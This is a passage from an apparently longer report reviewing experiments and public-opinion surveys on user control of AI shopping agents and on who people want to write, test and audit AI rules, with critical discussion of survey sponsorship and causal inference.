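| He and colleagues | Whether people could edit a plan or correct steps | Intervention, partly before the agent acted |
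| *When Interfaces “Act for You”* | Whether the assistant acted; how much it explained | Neither undo nor customisation varied separately |
| Schaap and colleagues | Whether people had the final say | Intervention |
| Paimann and colleagues | A stop button, explanations and warnings | Intervention and information |
| Dizon and colleagues | Whether an assistant was available, and instructions to use it | None; users chose what to delegate |
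| Pochampally and colleagues | The task | None; users described the control they wanted |

The version of the group-chat agent that could not use items marked as private comes closest to customisation, because the software enforced a limit the user had set. It raised trust by 0.88 points among people who approved every message. But people in all nine groups had marked items as private, so the comparison is between an agent that followed the user's limit and one that ignored it. An agent with no personal data raised trust by about as much, so people may have valued the absence of leaks more than the chance to set a limit.

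Editing a plan also gives an agent instructions before it acts, but only for one task. The OpenClaw study proposes, but did not test, standing rules for each type of action, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. Pochampally and colleagues warn that if such settings become too complicated, people may ignore them or choose settings that are far too permissive or too strict.

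None of these experiments let people set a lasting rule like Ana's and then measured how closely they checked the agent. A researcher could do this by asking one group of shoppers to choose a spending limit. Each person in a second group would receive a limit that someone in the first group had chosen, presented as the agent's standard setting. A third group would have no limit. The first two groups would have the same protection, so any difference in how often they checked orders would come from having chosen the limit. If the agent bought wrong items but never overspent, the limit would protect nobody, and people who checked less because they had set one would be making Ana's mistake.

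## Surveys of whom people want to oversee AI agents

Pollsters have asked people how much freedom they would give an agent like Ana's, and who should write the rules for AI and test it. But most recent large surveys covered AI in general, and few covered agents that act on a person's behalf.

### Approval before action

For *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI and shares them with developers and policymakers, surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about agents. About 80% of participants preferred an agent that asks before high-stakes actions, such as handling money, even if asking makes it slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI made a mistake. Most participants held the builders of AI mainly accountable, ahead of users and regulators.

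Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, had similar results. 77% wanted human approval before an agent acts, and only one in ten were fully comfortable with an agent acting independently. But only 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction themselves. At least 30% therefore wanted some kind of approval but not for every payment, which is what Ana's $50 rule provides. When asked about access to personal accounts, 44% chose to limit an agent to certain actions in apps they had picked.

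Blackbox also asked what people would do if an agent booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Of the respondents, 55% said they would keep the agent but limit it to non-financial tasks, 31% would keep using it for everything, and 14% would stop using it. If people behaved this way, they would make their settings stricter after a mistake, which would help Ana with her next order but not her first.

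### Sumsub's interest in verified agents

In the same survey, 78% said a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust, and 77% said agents should identify themselves to platforms. Sumsub, the identity-checking firm that commissioned the survey, could gain customers if platforms required agents to be verified.

The result may favour Blackbox's client even if Blackbox reported every answer accurately, because a sponsor can influence which features a survey covers and what it calls them. "Verified" is a reassuring word, and respondents could endorse the feature without paying for it or giving anything up. Blackbox calls verification the clearest signal of what would raise trust, but its article gives no comparable percentage for an outside audit or a spending limit. The sample may also have been unusually open to agents, since Blackbox classed only 24 of the 1,050 people as sceptics.

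A fairer test would ask a random third of respondents about a verified agent, another third about an audited one, and the rest about an agent with a meaningless, invented badge. If all three labels raised trust by about the same amount, the 78% would mostly measure how people respond to any badge.

### Should governments or technology firms write the rules?

People can approve of every safeguard when a pollster asks about them one at a time. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between whole packages instead. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. It concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. One of the choices looked like this:

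| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

A single choice of Proposal 1 does not show whether a person cares about safety, government or national rules. But each person made nine such choices, and a computer combined the features at random. On average, proposals from governments therefore had the same aims and reach as proposals from technology firms, so any difference in how often people chose them must come from who would write the rules.

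That difference was small. People were 2.9 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal if technology firms would write it, and 12.5 points more likely to choose one that put safety ahead of innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same author, so authorship could not affect the choice. These figures imply that in the remaining pairs, people chose the government's proposal about 52.5% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time.

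The average also hides differences between countries:

| Country | Effect of technology firms writing the rules (points) | Effect of putting safety first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| China | −10.5 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Germany | −5.7 | +21.0 |
| UK | −5.2 | +22.2 |
| US | −2.8 | +16.8 |
| India | −1.6 (not significant) | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | +2.6 | +9.3 |
| South Africa | +3.0 (not significant) | +14.2 |

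Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. Preferences also varied with where AI would be used. Having firms write the rules reduced support for a proposal by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but had no significant effect in the workplace. Shopping agents are probably closer to the workplace, because private firms are the main operators in both.

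The small average preference for governments may not be a settled opinion. People answered questions about the three subjects in random order, and their preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second set of questions than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. People therefore seem to have had almost no preference when they began, and may have formed one while answering.

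The experiment covered who should develop the rules, but not who should check that companies follow them. Its options did not include a licensed private auditor or a platform operator. It therefore cannot show whether people would accept an arrangement like Illinois's, where the state requires an audit and a private firm carries it out.

### Who should do the testing?

Gallup asked Americans about rules and testing separately, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The poll ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report these results, which add up to more than 100% because people could support several options:

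| Who should do it? | Write the rules | Test AI systems before release |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 54% | 48% |
| Companies together | 53% | Not reported |
| Each company for itself | 16% | 37% |
| Independent experts | Not reported | 72% |

Americans were about equally willing to have government or the industry as a whole write the rules, but they clearly preferred to have outsiders do the testing. The result supports third-party auditing in principle, but the published question does not specify who would choose and pay the experts. Some of the 72% might not consider an auditor independent if the developer hires it, as in Illinois.

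Outside checks did less well in the largest of these surveys. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They asked whether various safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system:

| Safeguard | Share more willing to trust |
|---|---|
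| A right to opt out of having one's data used | 86% |
| Monitoring of accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| A way for people to correct or override the system | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies on responsible use | 84% |
| Clear accountability when something goes wrong | 82% |
| Assurance by an independent third party | 74% |

KPMG helped fund the research and could earn money from checking AI systems, but the answers show little sign of its influence, since independent assurance, the service it could sell, came last. The phrase "assured by an independent third party" may be harder to picture than a right to override a decision. An outside auditor might do the monitoring that 84% wanted, so the lower figure for assurance doesn't show that people reject what auditors do.

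### Confidence in governments and companies

Many people who want regulation doubt that their government can provide it. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

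Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends partly on who is in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans lacked this confidence. In 2026, under a Republican president, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans did. A badge from a federal regulator might therefore reassure different people when the presidency changes parties, even if the inspectors did the same work.

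The wording of a question also affects the answers. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 47% had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, 20 points lower than the share who lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" in the other poll. The two polls may have been taken at different times, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

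Trust in companies' use of AI is low in the US and has recently fallen. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

The Collective Intelligence Project found that attitudes differed by region. About one in three participants in Asia generally trusted AI companies, while confidence in government institutions was lower. Europeans leaned towards public institutions and regulation and had less confidence in technology companies. People in Africa and the Middle East moderately trusted AI and strongly wanted human oversight. North Americans were optimistic about innovation but sceptical about accountability.

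The finding on Asia conflicts with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several large surveys and describes Southeast Asians as the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI. "Asia" is probably too broad a category. Gillespie and colleagues found that most people in China, India and Singapore had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, but at least half of people in Japan did not. A sample of about a thousand people worldwide is also too small to describe many individual countries well.

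Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging and advanced economies differed more in their confidence in big technology companies than in their confidence in governments. In emerging economies, 84% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64% in advanced ones. For governments, the figures were 65% and 58%. These figures include people with only moderate confidence. Only 30% of people in advanced economies had high confidence in big technology companies, which is much closer to Gallup's American figure.

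### Why these answers cannot show what causes trust

Only two of these surveys asked about agents:

| Survey | Place and date | Sample | Who ran or paid for it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | Several world regions; no date given | More than 1,000 | The project itself | Agents, and AI more broadly |
| Blackbox | Mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan; no date given | 1,050 consumers | Sumsub | Agents |
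| Lundgren and Tallberg | Seven countries; December 2025 | 14,239 adults | Researchers at two Swedish universities | AI in general: work, policing and warfare |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 47 countries; November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 | University of Melbourne and KPMG | AI in general, or generative, healthcare or hiring AI |
| Vigers and Lall | US; April to May 2025 | Representative sample of adults | Gallup and SCSP | AI in general |
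| Gallup, with Bentley University | US; 2026 | Adults | Gallup and Bentley University | AI in general |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US; February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Pew Research Center | AI in general, and chatbots |

Answers about AI in general may not apply to agents. In China, 69% told Gillespie and colleagues that current laws and safeguards for AI were adequate. In Blackbox's survey, which also covered Hong Kong and Taiwan, only 39% trusted existing rules to protect them if an agent made a mistake. Even when asked about agents, most people have to imagine using them. The Collective Intelligence Project found that hardly anyone had let AI handle their money. People can easily say they want to approve everything an agent does if they have never faced 40 approval requests in a day.

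People also support nearly every safeguard that pollsters propose. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, between 64% and 76% supported each of five kinds of regulation, including regulation by the AI industry itself. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between proposals and to rate each one from 1 to 7. Their results imply an average rating of about 4.8 for the most popular combination of features and 4.5 for the least popular, so people leaned towards supporting even the least popular combination.

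People may want rules for AI because they distrust it. Vigers and Lall report that 30% of Americans who wanted to keep safety rules, even if that meant slower development, trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Distrust probably led people to want rules, rather than rules making them distrustful. But Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no correlation between support for regulation and trust in technology companies (0.04) or in government (0.06). Support for regulation may therefore depend more on distrust of AI than on distrust of these institutions.

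Gillespie and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about cause and effect. In their statistical model, confidence in institutions and current safeguards is the strongest driver of trust in AI. People who thought the rules were adequate trusted AI more, with a correlation of 0.67. But 83% of respondents did not know of any AI law, regulation or government policy in their country, so most of them cannot have been judging particular rules.

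General optimism could produce the same correlation. Suppose half the population are optimists, of whom 90% trust AI and 90% think the rules are adequate. The other half are pessimists, for whom both figures are 10%. If the two opinions are unrelated within each group, their correlation across the population is 0.64, even though neither opinion affects the other. Only an experiment that varies the oversight people see, or the control they have, can rule out this explanation.

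Reported trust also does not show how much people rely on AI. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults surveyed in June, found that Americans' use of AI had increased significantly in a year while their trust stayed low.

Surveys are better suited to measuring what people know. The 83% who had not heard of any rules cannot be avoiding products because their regulators are lax, as some users do in the game-theory models, and even the rest may not know how well the rules are enforced. Researchers could study this in Illinois once developers start publishing summaries of their audits. They could survey the same users before and after a critical summary comes out, ask who had heard of it, and compare how much work each group then gives the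 developer's product.
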